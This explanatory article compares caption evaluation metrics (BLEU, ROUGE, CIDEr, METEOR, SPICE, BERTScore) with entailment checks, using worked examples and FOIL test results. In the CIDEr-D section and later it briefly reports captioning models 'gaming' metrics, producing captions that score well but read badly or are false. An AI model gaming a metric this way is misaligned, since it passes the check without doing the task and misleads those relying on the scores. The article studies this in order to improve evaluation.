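# Why word-overlap metrics reward captions with one critical error, and what entailment checks can correct

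## How captions are scored by shared words and by entailment

Image captioning means generating a sentence that describes a picture. Video captioning does the same for a clip, so the sentence has to name the action as well as the objects. Captioning is used in online search and in tools for people with impaired sight. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, treat it as a basic component of language models that take images as input.

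A picture has many correct descriptions, so researchers score a generated caption (the *candidate caption*) by how close it comes to captions that people wrote for the same image (the *reference captions*). Metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr measure closeness by counting shared words and phrases. They are fast and need little compute, but a candidate with one wrong word keeps most of its matches and therefore most of its score. Entailment checks correct for this by testing whether someone who accepts the reference caption would conclude that the candidate is true.

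### Reference captions and automatic scores

The best-known collection of reference captions, *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), has over a million sentences written by crowdworkers. Workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without including unimportant details or guessing what happened before or after. Most images have five references, but a random 5,000 of the test images have 40, because many metrics agree better with human judgement when given more references. Video collections often have more references per item. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2017) uses two collections, one with 20 references per clip and one with 40.

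Having people judge every candidate caption is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, as Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) point out in *CIDEr*. In the neighbouring field of text summarization, Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation at one annual contest would take more than 3,000 hours. Reference captions only have to be written once, and a program can then use them to score a new model in seconds, as often as its developers like.

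Most of these programs work with *n-grams*, sequences of *n* consecutive words. The caption "a man is playing basketball" contains five 1-grams (its words), four 2-grams ("a man", "man is", "is playing", "playing basketball"), three 3-grams and two 4-grams. An *overlap metric* is a score computed from the words or n-grams that the candidate and reference share. None of the overlap metrics below takes the image as input. Sarto and colleagues list this as one of the metrics' weaknesses, but note that the field uses them extensively.

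In the formulas, *c* is the candidate, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are its *m* references, and *h*ₖ(*x*) is the number of times the n-gram *k* occurs in the text *x*.

### BLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, start from the idea that a good machine translation resembles a professional human one. For each length *n*, BLEU computes a *precision*, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

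$$p_n = \frac{\sum_k \min\big(h_k(c),\ \max_j h_k(s_j)\big)}{\sum_k h_k(c)}$$

The sums run over all *n*-grams. The minimum in the numerator, called *clipping*, limits the count of each *n*-gram to the most times it occurs in any single reference. For the candidate "man man man man man" and the reference "a man is playing basketball", clipping lowers the word precision from 1 to 1/5.

BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of the precisions for *n* = 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a brevity penalty *b*:

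$$\text{BLEU-4} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad b = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1 - l_s/l_c}\big)$$

Here *l*_c is the candidate's length in words and *l*_s is the length of the reference closest to it in length, so the penalty *b* falls below 1 only when the candidate is shorter than that reference. The penalty is needed because precision alone favours short output. The fragment "man is playing basketball" has a precision of 1 at every *n*, and only the penalty, *e*^(1 − 5/4) = 0.779, lowers its score below the maximum.

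BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any factor is zero, and a short caption often shares no four-word sequence with any reference. BLEU therefore normally adds up the matching sequences and the total sequences over a whole test set before dividing. Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of English-speaking judges on Chinese–English translation, but they compared five translators (three systems and two people), each averaged over many sentences. Chen and colleagues warn that BLEU performs poorly on single sentences.

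### A harmless change, worked through

The candidate caption "the man is playing basketball" differs from the reference "a man is playing basketball" only in its article, and no reader would call it wrong.

| *n* | n-grams in the candidate | without a match | precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | "the" | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | "the man" | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | "the man is" | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | "the man is playing" | 1/2 |

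The product of the four precisions is 1/5, and its fourth root is 0.669. Both captions have five words, so the brevity penalty is *e*⁰ = 1 and BLEU-4 is 0.669. One trivial substitution at the edge of the sentence lowers the score by a third because it removes one matching n-gram of each length.

### ROUGE

ROUGE was Lin's counterpart to BLEU for summaries, and its basic version measures *recall*, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate reproduces. ROUGE-1 does this for single words:

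$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_k \min\big(h_k(c),\ h_k(s_j)\big)}{\sum_j \sum_k h_k(s_j)}$$

The candidate with "the" reproduces four of the reference's five words, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.8.

ROUGE-L, the version more common in captioning, drops n-grams in favour of the *longest common subsequence*: the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let *l*(*c*, *s*ⱼ) be its length, and |*c*| and |*s*ⱼ| the lengths of the two texts. Then

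$$R = \max_j \frac{l(c, s_j)}{|s_j|}, \qquad P = \max_j \frac{l(c, s_j)}{|c|}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

*R* is recall, *P* is precision, and β sets their relative weight. The COCO evaluation server uses β = 1.2, which favours recall slightly. For the basketball pair, the longest common subsequence is "man is playing basketball", which is four of the five words in each caption. *R* and *P* are therefore both 0.8, so ROUGE-L is 0.8 for any β.

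Lin illustrates the sensitivity to word order with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one 2-gram with it, so a 2-gram count scores them equally. ROUGE-L with β = 1 correctly ranks the candidate that keeps the order higher, at 0.75 against 0.5, but the one that swaps killer and victim still gets half the maximum score.

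### CIDEr and CIDEr-D

Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr for captions from the start. BLEU and ROUGE count "a" and "basketball" alike, though only one of them tells a reader much about the picture. CIDEr gives each n-gram a weight, known as *tf-idf* (term frequency times inverse document frequency):

$$g_k(x) = \frac{h_k(x)}{\sum_l h_l(x)} \ \log\!\left(\frac{N_{\text{img}}}{d_k}\right)$$

The fraction is the share of the text's n-grams that are *k*. In the logarithm, *N*_img is the number of images in the dataset and *d*ₖ is the number of images with at least one reference containing *k*. An n-gram that appears in references for nearly every image has a weight close to zero, and a rare one has a large weight.

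The weights of all n-grams of length *n* in a text form a vector, **g**ⁿ. CIDEr compares the candidate's vector with each reference's by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they have no n-gram in common. It then averages over the references and over the four lengths:

$$\text{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\mathbf{g}^n(c)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(c)\rVert\ \lVert \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

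The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and the double bars mean a vector's length. The formula is still in use, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) restates it as a measure for descriptions of traffic scenes.

If every n-gram had the same weight, the cosines for the basketball pair would again be 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and CIDEr would be their average, 0.679. But CIDEr gives more weight to n-grams that occur in the references of fewer images. Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 images, "a" occurs in the references of 990, "is" of 700, "the" of 600, "man" of 300, "playing" of 80 and "basketball" of 10 (the counts are invented, but the order is plausible). With natural logarithms, the inverse document frequency is 4.6 for "basketball", 0.5 for "the" and 0.01 for "a". The cosine for single words rises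 from 0.8 to 0.996, since the captions differ only in words with little weight. CIDEr thus penalizes the harmless change less than BLEU does, at least for single words.

CIDEr-D is the variant that the COCO server and most captioning papers use. Its designers worried about *gaming*, where a model learns to produce sentences that score well and read badly, and they made three changes. Original CIDEr reduces words to their stems, so that "fishing" matches "fished"; CIDEr-D compares the words as written. Long candidates that repeat a few safe words could raise the original score, so CIDEr-D adds a penalty for a difference in length. A model could still repeat words until the length came out right, so CIDEr-D also clips:

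$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\ \frac{\min\big(\mathbf{g}^n(c),\,\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\big)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(c)\rVert\ \lVert \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

Here *l*(·) is length in words, σ is 6, and the minimum takes the smaller of the two weights for each n-gram. A length difference of one word multiplies the score by 0.986, and a difference of six words multiplies it by 0.607. As in CIDEr, the final score is the average over *n* = 1 to 4. The factor of 10 only scales the scores to the range of the other metrics, so CIDEr-D runs from 0 to 10. Many papers multiply all their scores by 100, so a caption's reported CIDEr-D can be in the hundreds.

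CIDEr measures how typical a caption is. Vedantam and colleagues distinguish this from how much people like a caption, writing that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." To test CIDEr, they showed people two candidates and a reference and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference, but did not ask whether either was true. The candidate that won against most of the references counted as the right answer. On photographs, with 24 references, CIDEr picked the winner in 82% of pairs and people did so in 90%. When one candidate belonged to a different image, CIDEr was right 99.7% of the time. When both were human captions of the right image, it was right 71.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for BLEU-4.

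Word overlap tracks correctness only loosely, as the scores of human captions show. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each COCO test image and scored it as if a model had produced it. These captions got a BLEU-4 of 0.217, a ROUGE-L of 0.484 and a CIDEr-D of 0.854 against five references, and 0.471, 0.626 and 0.910 against 40. People describe the same scene in different words, and overlap metrics count much of the difference as error.

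### Entailment, neutral and contradiction

Entailment is a relation between two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. The premise entails the hypothesis if a reader who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. Logicians ask for more, namely that the hypothesis hold in every possible circumstance in which the premise holds. Work on language technology usually settles for what a sensible reader would infer, common knowledge included. There are two other labels. In a *contradiction* the premise rules the hypothesis out, and a *neutral* premise leaves it undecided. With "a man is playing basketball" as the premise:

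- "A man is playing a sport" is entailed, because basketball is a sport.
- "A man is playing basketball with his brother" is neutral. It may be true, but nothing in the premise settles who else is on the court.
- "The man is asleep" is a contradiction.

Entailment can hold in only one direction. "A man is playing basketball" entails "a man is playing a sport", but the reverse pair is neutral because the sport might not be basketball. If one caption contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Two captions that entail each other have the same meaning, as "a man is playing basketball" and "the man is playing basketball" do when both describe the same clip.

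The direction of entailment affects the score. Pasunuru and Bansal use the human caption as the premise and the generated caption as the hypothesis. A generated caption can therefore still pass if it is vaguer than the human caption, but not if it adds a detail the human caption doesn't support.

The contradiction label assumes that both sentences describe the same event. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, give the example of two sentences about a sunken boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. These contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but both can be true if there were two boats. Captions mostly avoid this ambiguity because the reference and candidate describe the same image or clip.

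### How a classifier learns the labels

An *entailment classifier* is a model that takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns a probability for each of the three labels, adding up to 1. This task is also called natural language inference (NLI). The model is trained on a large set of pairs that people have labelled. For each pair, it computes the probabilities, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the human label. After many passes through the data, the classifier can label pairs it has never seen.

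The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs of captions, was the first dataset large enough to train neural networks well on this task. Bowman and colleagues took their premises almost entirely from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 human captions for some 30,000 photographs. They showed crowdworkers a caption without its photograph and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. Four more workers labelled about a tenth of the pairs again. Counting the original label, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.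 Agreement was lowest on the neutral label, which makes sense because that label covers everything between "must be true" and "cannot be true".

In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same method for the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI). Its 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of spoken and written English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction but not image captions. The strongest classifier in their comparison labelled 86.7% of SNLI's test pairs correctly after training on SNLI, but 60.7% after training on MNLI alone. SNLI is the closer match for short, literal descriptions of scenes, and Pasunuru and Bansal trained their classifier on it. Both corpora have biases that a classifier can learn, but they are still used to test large language models, as in *Lost in Inference* (2024).

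### In what sense overlap is undirected

Pasunuru and Bansal call the n-gram matching in CIDEr and BLEU "undirected", but BLEU isn't literally undirected. Swapping the candidate and reference can change its score, because it divides by the number of n-grams in the candidate and penalizes only short candidates. CIDEr with a single reference is symmetric, because it is the cosine of two vectors. ROUGE-L is also symmetric when β = 1, but ROUGE-1 is not, because it divides by the length of the reference.

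But none of these asymmetries has anything to do with implication, as the basketball captions show when each takes its turn as the reference:

| Reference | Candidate | Label | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (β = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man is playing basketball | the man is playing basketball | entailment | 0.669 | 0.800 |
| a man is playing basketball | a man is playing a sport | entailment | 0.508 | 0.739 |
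| a man is playing a sport | a man is playing basketball | neutral | 0.548 | 0.716 |

In the last row, the candidate names a sport for which the reference gives no evidence. BLEU-4 still scores it higher than the entailed candidate above it, "A man is playing a sport", simply because the entailed candidate is one word longer and so contains more n-grams that can fail to match. ROUGE-L ranks the two correctly, but only because β = 1.2 gives more weight to recall. At β = 1, both score 0.727.

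Word overlap carries some information about entailment, and researchers tried early on to use it. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) list a talk by Diana Pérez and Enrique Alfonseca on applying BLEU to the task. To measure how useful such information is on caption pairs, Bowman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three kinds of feature: the BLEU score of the hypothesis against the premise, the difference in length and the amount of word overlap. It labeled 50.4% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78.2% when they added features for the words in the hypothesis and for pairs of words across the two sentences, which let the classifier learn, for instance, that a banana in the premise makes a person eating more likely.

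## Why one wrong word costs so little

A wrong word can only break the n-grams that contain it. All the others still match and count in full, whatever the wrong word has done to the meaning. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, note that n-gram overlap is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for two sentences to mean the same. Small changes to the reference "a man is playing basketball" illustrate both halves of that remark:

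| Candidate | Change | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (β = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man is playing basketball | harmless article | 0.669 | 0.800 |
| a man is playing football | wrong object | 0.669 | 0.800 |
| no man is playing basketball | denial | 0.669 | 0.800 |
| a man is watching basketball | wrong action | 0 | 0.800 |
| a man is not playing basketball | denial | 0 | 0.924 |
| a man is now playing basketball | harmless addition | 0 | 0.924 |
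| the guy plays basketball | true paraphrase | 0 | 0.218 |

Substituting "football" or "no" gives exactly the same score as the harmless substitution of "the". Each replaces a word at one end of the sentence, so each removes one n-gram match of each length, and neither metric uses any other information.

"Watching" is further into the caption, so it breaks one single-word match, two of the four 2-grams, two of the three 3-grams and both 4-grams. With no 4-gram left, BLEU-4 is zero. This doesn't show that BLEU caught the error, because the caption with "now" is true and also gets zero. Some versions of BLEU smooth the zero into a small positive number for single sentences, but no smoothing can separate "not" from "now" because the two captions have identical match counts.

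The caption negated with "not" scores higher on ROUGE-L than the one with a harmless change of article. Adding "not" leaves the whole reference as a subsequence of the caption, so recall is 1 and only precision falls, to 5/6. ROUGE-1, which measures only recall, gives the negated caption a perfect score. The accurate paraphrase scores lowest because "basketball" is the only word it shares with the reference.

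The same thing happens with real captions. Anderson and colleagues took two COCO captions of different images, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". With the first as the reference, the second gets a BLEU-4 score of 0.418 because they share the five-word phrase "standing on top of a". But two captions of the same image, "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it", have no words in common and score zero.

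### Swapped roles

Some false captions contain no wrong words. Against the reference "a dog chases a man", the candidate "a man chases a dog" has a ROUGE-1 of 1.0 because it uses the same five words. Three of its four 2-grams also match, but none of its 3-grams do, so its BLEU-4 is zero. Its ROUGE-L is 0.6.

The score is no longer zero when the swapped parts are longer. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, point out that a metric with a short n-gram window only mildly penalizes "B because A" in place of "A because B". If A and B are ten words each and share no n-grams, swapping them breaks only the n-grams of two or more words that contain "because". The precisions for one-word to four-word n-grams are then 1, 0.9, 0.842 and 0.778, which gives a BLEU-4 of 0.876.

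Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, calculated how much reordering BLEU allows. One can cut a candidate translation between any two neighbouring words that don't form a matching 2-gram, then reorder the pieces without losing a match. Their example, an 18-word translation with ten matching 2-grams, splits into eight pieces. These can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, all scoring at least as high as the original.

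### Longer captions

The cost of an error shrinks as the caption grows. Take a candidate of *L* words that copies its only reference except for one wrong word, at least three words from either end. The wrong word belongs to *n* of the *L* − *n* + 1 n-grams of length *n*, so

$$p_n = \frac{L-2n+1}{L-n+1}, \qquad \text{BLEU-4} = \left(\frac{(L-5)(L-7)}{L\,(L-2)}\right)^{1/4}$$

If the only wrong word in an *L*-word caption is the last one, it belongs to only one n-gram of each length, so BLEU-4 is (1 − 4/*L*)^(1/4). ROUGE-L is 1 − 1/*L* wherever the wrong word appears.

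| Words in the caption | BLEU-4, last word wrong | BLEU-4, middle word wrong | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 0.863 | 0.597 | 0.889 |
| 20 | 0.946 | 0.858 | 0.950 |
| 40 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.975 |

Nine words is a typical length, since the photograph captions that Vedantam and colleagues collected average 8.8. In a 20-word caption, even one wrong word in the middle leaves BLEU-4 at 0.858. Inserting "not" in the middle leaves it at 0.866, although the same insertion reduced the five-word caption's score to zero.

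Pooling matches over a test set dilutes errors further. Suppose a set has 1,000 five-word captions, of which 900 copy their references exactly and 100 differ only in ending with the wrong object. Each false caption loses one match at each length from one to four words, so the pooled precisions are 0.98, 0.975, 0.967 and 0.95. BLEU-4 for the whole set is 0.968, even though one caption in ten is false.

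Generated captions are rarely near-copies of a reference, and where a caption already departs from the references, a further error can leave its score unchanged. Callison-Burch and colleagues observe that the unmatched words "when" and "taken" in their example could be replaced with "black" and "helicopters" without changing the score. Similarly, "a young guy is playing basketball" and "a young giraffe is playing basketball" get the same BLEU and ROUGE scores against the basketball reference.

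Another case comes from a 2005 contest for translation systems. A reference translation reported that Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference. One system omitted the boycott but matched 27 words, 20 two-word sequences, 15 three-word sequences and 10 four-word sequences. In another entry, English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. It said he "will not attend" and matched 24, 19, 15 and 12. The counts are close, but when two judges rated how much of the meaning each translation conveyed, they gave the first 3 and 2 out of 5 and the second 5 and 4.

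### CIDEr and rare words

CIDEr needs separate treatment because it gives rare n-grams more weight. The invented dataset of 1,000 images from the previous section will serve again, with a few more words. Let "football" occur in the references of 10 images, as "basketball" does, "woman" in 250, "guy" in 50, "plays" in 40, and "no" and "bearded" in 5 each. For single words, compared as written, the cosines with the reference are:

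| Candidate | Cosine, single words |
|---|---|
| the man is playing basketball | 0.996 |
| a woman is playing basketball | 0.943 |
| no man is playing basketball | 0.714 |
| a bearded man is playing basketball | 0.714 |
| the guy plays basketball | 0.615 |
| a man is playing football | 0.273 |

CIDEr clearly catches the wrong object here. When a wrong word replaces an equally rare one and no word repeats, the cosine is

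$$\frac{S}{S + w^2}$$

where *w* is the weight of the replaced word and *S* is the sum of the squared weights of the words that still match. "Basketball" has a squared weight of 21.2, and the other four words have 8.0 between them. The error therefore removes almost three quarters of the total. Longer n-grams add to the effect, since any n-gram that contains "basketball" is at least as rare as the word itself.

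Under the same formula, a caption with a wrong word can still score high in two cases. In the first, the wrong word is common. Writing "woman" for "man" is as false as writing "football" for "basketball", but "man" and "woman" have little weight, so the cosine stays at 0.943. In the second, the caption has other rare words that are correct. If both captions also mention a kilt and a windmill, each as rare as basketball, *S* rises from 8.0 to 50.4. The cosine for the caption with "football" then rises from 0.27 to 0.70, ignoring the small words that would come with the additions. Pasunuru and Bansal encountered false captions with high CIDEr scores while training their own models.

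The denial loses points only because "no" is a rare word in captions. "Bearded" is equally rare in this dataset and loses the same number of points, even if the man in the picture has a beard. Both captions still rank above the true paraphrase, and the gap widens for longer n-grams, where the paraphrase has no matches.

Rarity also explains why CIDEr almost always identified captions of the wrong image in the test by Vedantam and colleagues. A caption from a random other image usually has all its rare words wrong, so that result is little evidence of how well CIDEr detects one wrong word.

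### Several references

Adding references gives false captions, as well as true ones, more chances to match. Suppose a photograph shows a couple, and two people correctly describe it as "a man is holding a baby" and "a woman is holding a dog". The candidate "a man is holding a dog" is wrong, yet each of its n-grams up to length four occurs in at least one reference. For example, "man is holding a" occurs in the first and "is holding a dog" in the second. All three captions have six words, so there is no brevity penalty, and the candidate gets the maximum BLEU-4 score of 1.0.

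CIDEr compares the candidate with one reference at a time and averages the results, but the false caption can still score as high as a true one. With equal weights for all n-grams, the false caption gets 0.773 against the first reference and 0.577 against the second, an average of 0.675. An exact copy of the first reference gets 1 and 0.35, which also averages 0.675. The averages match because the false caption is moderately close to both references, while the true one is identical to one and far from the other. ROUGE-L takes the best match instead of the average, so it does separate them, giving the false caption 0.833 and the true one 1.

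Callison-Burch and colleagues built an extreme case from four reference translations about a prisoner's flight to Miami. Their string of fragments, which begins "was being led to the calm as he was", has the same BLEU score as the real system output they started from. They warn that such mixtures become more likely with each added reference.

This conflicts with the usual advice to collect more references. In a pilot study with up to 100 references per image, Vedantam and colleagues found that ROUGE-1's agreement with human choices rose from 0.63 with one reference to 0.77 with five, but BLEU-1 got worse as references were added. They attribute this to BLEU-1's use of the maximum over references, which makes a match with a poor reference more likely. Video captioning has many references per clip, so a caption can combine fragments from many different references.

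### METEOR

Three well-known metrics go beyond matching identical words. One of them, METEOR, also accepts words with the same stem, synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, and phrases from a paraphrase table. In *Meteor 1.3*, Denkowski and Lavie (2011) added a distinction between *function words* and *content words*. They reasoned that when two translations differ by a single word, a wrong main verb matters more than a wrong article. Any word that makes up at least a thousandth of a large body of text counts as a function word, and in the English version it has a third of the weight of a content word.

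With weighted precision *P* and recall *R*, *m* matched words and *ch* unbroken runs of matches, the English score is

$$\text{METEOR} = \left(1 - 0.6\left(\frac{ch}{m}\right)^{0.2}\right)\frac{P\,R}{0.85\,P + 0.15\,R}$$

An exact match counts as 1, a synonym as 0.8, and a stem or paraphrase as 0.6. The table below applies these weights to the basketball captions, assuming that "a", "the", "is", "no" and "not" are function words and that the paraphrase table pairs "guy" with "man". The last column is for SPICE, the next metric.

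| Candidate | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| the man is playing basketball | 0.50 | 1 |
| no man is playing basketball | 0.50 | 1 |
| a man is not playing basketball | 0.49 | 1 |
| a man is playing football | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| a man is watching basketball | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| the guy plays basketball | 0.27 | 0.33 |

METEOR scores the captions with the wrong object and the wrong action below the one with a harmless change of article. Neither BLEU nor ROUGE-L ranks both errors below that change. But the same weighting penalizes negation only lightly, because English usually negates with a short, frequent word. Even if "no" counted as a content word, the caption containing it would still score 0.48. The true paraphrase still scores lowest because its matches are partial and the missing "is" splits them into two runs.

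### SPICE

Anderson and colleagues designed SPICE to compare what captions assert. A parser turns each caption into a *scene graph*, which lists objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For the basketball reference, the list would be (man), (basketball) and (man, play, basketball). The SPICE score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over these entries. WordNet synonyms count as matches, but an entry with one wrong element gets no credit.

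This penalizes wrong objects heavily. "Football" fails to match as an object and also breaks the relation that contains it, so only one of three entries matches. A wrong attribute lowers the score much less. Anderson and colleagues break the tennis court caption into six statements: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and she is on top of it. Changing "girl" to "boy" breaks four of the six and gives a score of 0.33. Changing "young" to "old" breaks one and gives 0.83. A wrong attribute therefore lowers the score less in a longer caption, much as it does in BLEU.

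A scene graph has no entry for something that is absent. If the parser ignores "no" and "not", both negated captions have the same entries as the reference and get a perfect score, as in the table. The paraphrase scores 1 if WordNet lists "guy" and "man" in the same synonym set, and 0.33 if it doesn't.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *CapProbe* that n-gram metrics, in which they include SPICE, cannot evaluate negation or relations. This is too strong for relations, because SPICE gives a caption that swaps who chases whom 0.67 instead of 1. Their objection that SPICE matches entries in isolation, and so loses track of which belong together, is better founded. SPICE merges the graphs of all references and keeps a single entry for all objects of one kind. If the references are "a tall man is holding a baby" and "a short man is holding a dog", the merged graph has one man who is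 both tall and short and holds both the baby and the dog. All four entries of the false candidate "a tall man is holding a dog" then match, and it scores 0.727, the same as a copy of either reference.

Parsing errors can also lower the score of a correct caption. *Video Description* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the example "white dog swimming through river", where a parser might take "swimming" for an object and "dog" for an attribute.

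SPICE scores correlate with human judgements much better for whole systems than for single captions. The correlation with human judgements of overall quality was 0.88 across the entries to a 2015 COCO captioning contest, compared with 0.43 for CIDEr. On individual captions from another collection, it was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.73 between human judges.

### BERTScore

BERTScore measures how similar words are instead of requiring exact matches. A language model such as BERT turns each word into a vector that also reflects the words around it. For each word in the reference, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the candidate, then averages these similarities to get recall. It computes precision the same way, but matches each candidate word to the reference. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence.

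Zhang and colleagues wanted to give paraphrases their due. For the reference "people like foreign cars", both BLEU and METEOR prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". Word vectors help with that, but the score is still an average over words. Say "football" and "basketball" have a similarity of 0.8, and all other words match perfectly. The caption with the wrong sport then gets 0.96 at five words and 0.99 at twenty. A true paraphrase in which every word has a similarity of 0.9 gets only 0.9. Wrong objects tend to resemble the right ones, since a captioning model is likelier to confuse two ball games than a ball game and a teapot, so partial credit for similarity often goes to errors. (These similarities are made up, and in practice one changed word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours a little.)

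Adding "not" to a caption lowers its precision but barely changes its recall. "A man is not playing basketball" contains every word of the reference, so its recall stays close to 1, and "not" can affect it only by changing the vectors of neighbouring words. Yet recall correlated best with human judgments when Zhang and colleagues tested twelve captioning systems from the COCO contest. Its correlation was 0.89, or 0.92 with extra weight for rare words, compared with −0.11 for precision and 0.32 for the two combined.

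Context gives BERTScore some sensitivity to word order. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 667 examples from a collection in which many false paraphrases come from swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase outscores a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BLEU and METEOR each reached 0.53, ROUGE-L 0.54 and BERTScore 0.69. A classifier trained on such pairs reached 0.83.

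Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, argue that better word matching cannot solve this problem because similarity is the wrong thing to measure. They compare "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine" with "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia". The two sentences are very similar in meaning, so a high similarity score would be correct, but the second is useless as a translation of the first. In their view, a good candidate and its reference imply each other.

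## Tests of whether metrics notice a single error

By this arithmetic, overlap metrics should usually score a correct caption above a copy of it with one wrong word, because the wrong word can lose matches but rarely gains any. They should also usually score a near-copy of the reference with one wrong word above a true caption that is worded differently. Experiments confirm both predictions, so the same metric can look dependable in one test and do worse than chance in another. Researchers planted the errors in these tests, but three further studies compared scores with human judgements of text that models had generated.

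### A caption against its own corrupted copy

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, planted errors in COCO captions by replacing one noun with another from the same broad category, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle" or "bird" with "dog". To ensure that the altered caption, called a *foil*, was false, they inserted only nouns for objects that COCO's annotators had not marked in the image. To limit the errors to prominent objects, they replaced a noun only if at least two of the image's captions contained it. This produced millions of foils, and they kept those to which a captioning model assigned the highest probability. The final dataset has 297,268 pairs of a true caption and its foil. People can easily tell true captions from foils. On a sample of 984 captions shown with their images, the majority verdict of three judges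 was right 92.9% of the time.

FOIL was originally a test for models that take an image as input. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) adapted it to test metrics. For each of 32,000 images, they scored a true caption and a foil, using other human captions of the image as references, and counted how often the true caption scored higher. Random guessing would favor the true caption 50% of the time.

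| Metric | One reference | Four references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 66.5% | 82.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| SPICE | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| METEOR | 78.8% | 85.4% |
| CIDEr | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| BERTScore | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIPScore (image only) | 87.2% | 87.2% |

CLIPScore, the paper's own metric, compares the caption with the image and needs no references. With four references, CIDEr does better than CLIPScore, and even BLEU-4 scores the true caption higher more than 80% of the time.

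The few failures of BLEU and ROUGE-L are probably ties. The foil names something absent from the picture, so the references hardly ever contain the wrong noun, and the foil can rarely score higher than the true caption. But a reference may not contain the right noun either, because its writer chose "bike" over "bicycle" or left the object out. Both captions then get the same score. If BLEU-4 never scored the foil higher, and Hessel and colleagues broke ties at random, as they did in another of their tests, an accuracy of 66.5% would mean that BLEU-4 scored the true caption higher in only a third of the pairs and tied on the rest. With four references, it would have scored the true caption higher in 65%.

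Much of the gain from extra references comes from how Shekhar and colleagues chose their nouns. At least two captions of each image contain the right noun, so when one of them becomes the candidate, at least one of the remaining captions still contains it. The extra references can only help the true caption. In the example of the couple holding a baby and a dog, they helped the false caption because its wrong noun was right for another part of the scene, but FOIL excludes such cases by design.

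FOIL also favors CIDEr, which gives rare words more weight, because all the errors are nouns, and nouns tend to be rare words. The collection has no negations and no wrong verbs.

The results for video are similar. *Models See Hallucinations* (Liu and Wan, 2023) reports a test on 1,900 pairs of paragraphs. One paragraph in each pair has a wrong visual detail in at least one sentence. CIDEr preferred the correct paragraph in 77.9% of pairs, BLEU-4 in 66.1%, ROUGE-L in 56.7% and BERTScore in 86.7%. Researchers still use such tests. *BEiTScore* (2026), which proposes another metric that compares captions with images, reports results on a version of FOIL that covers objects outside COCO's categories.

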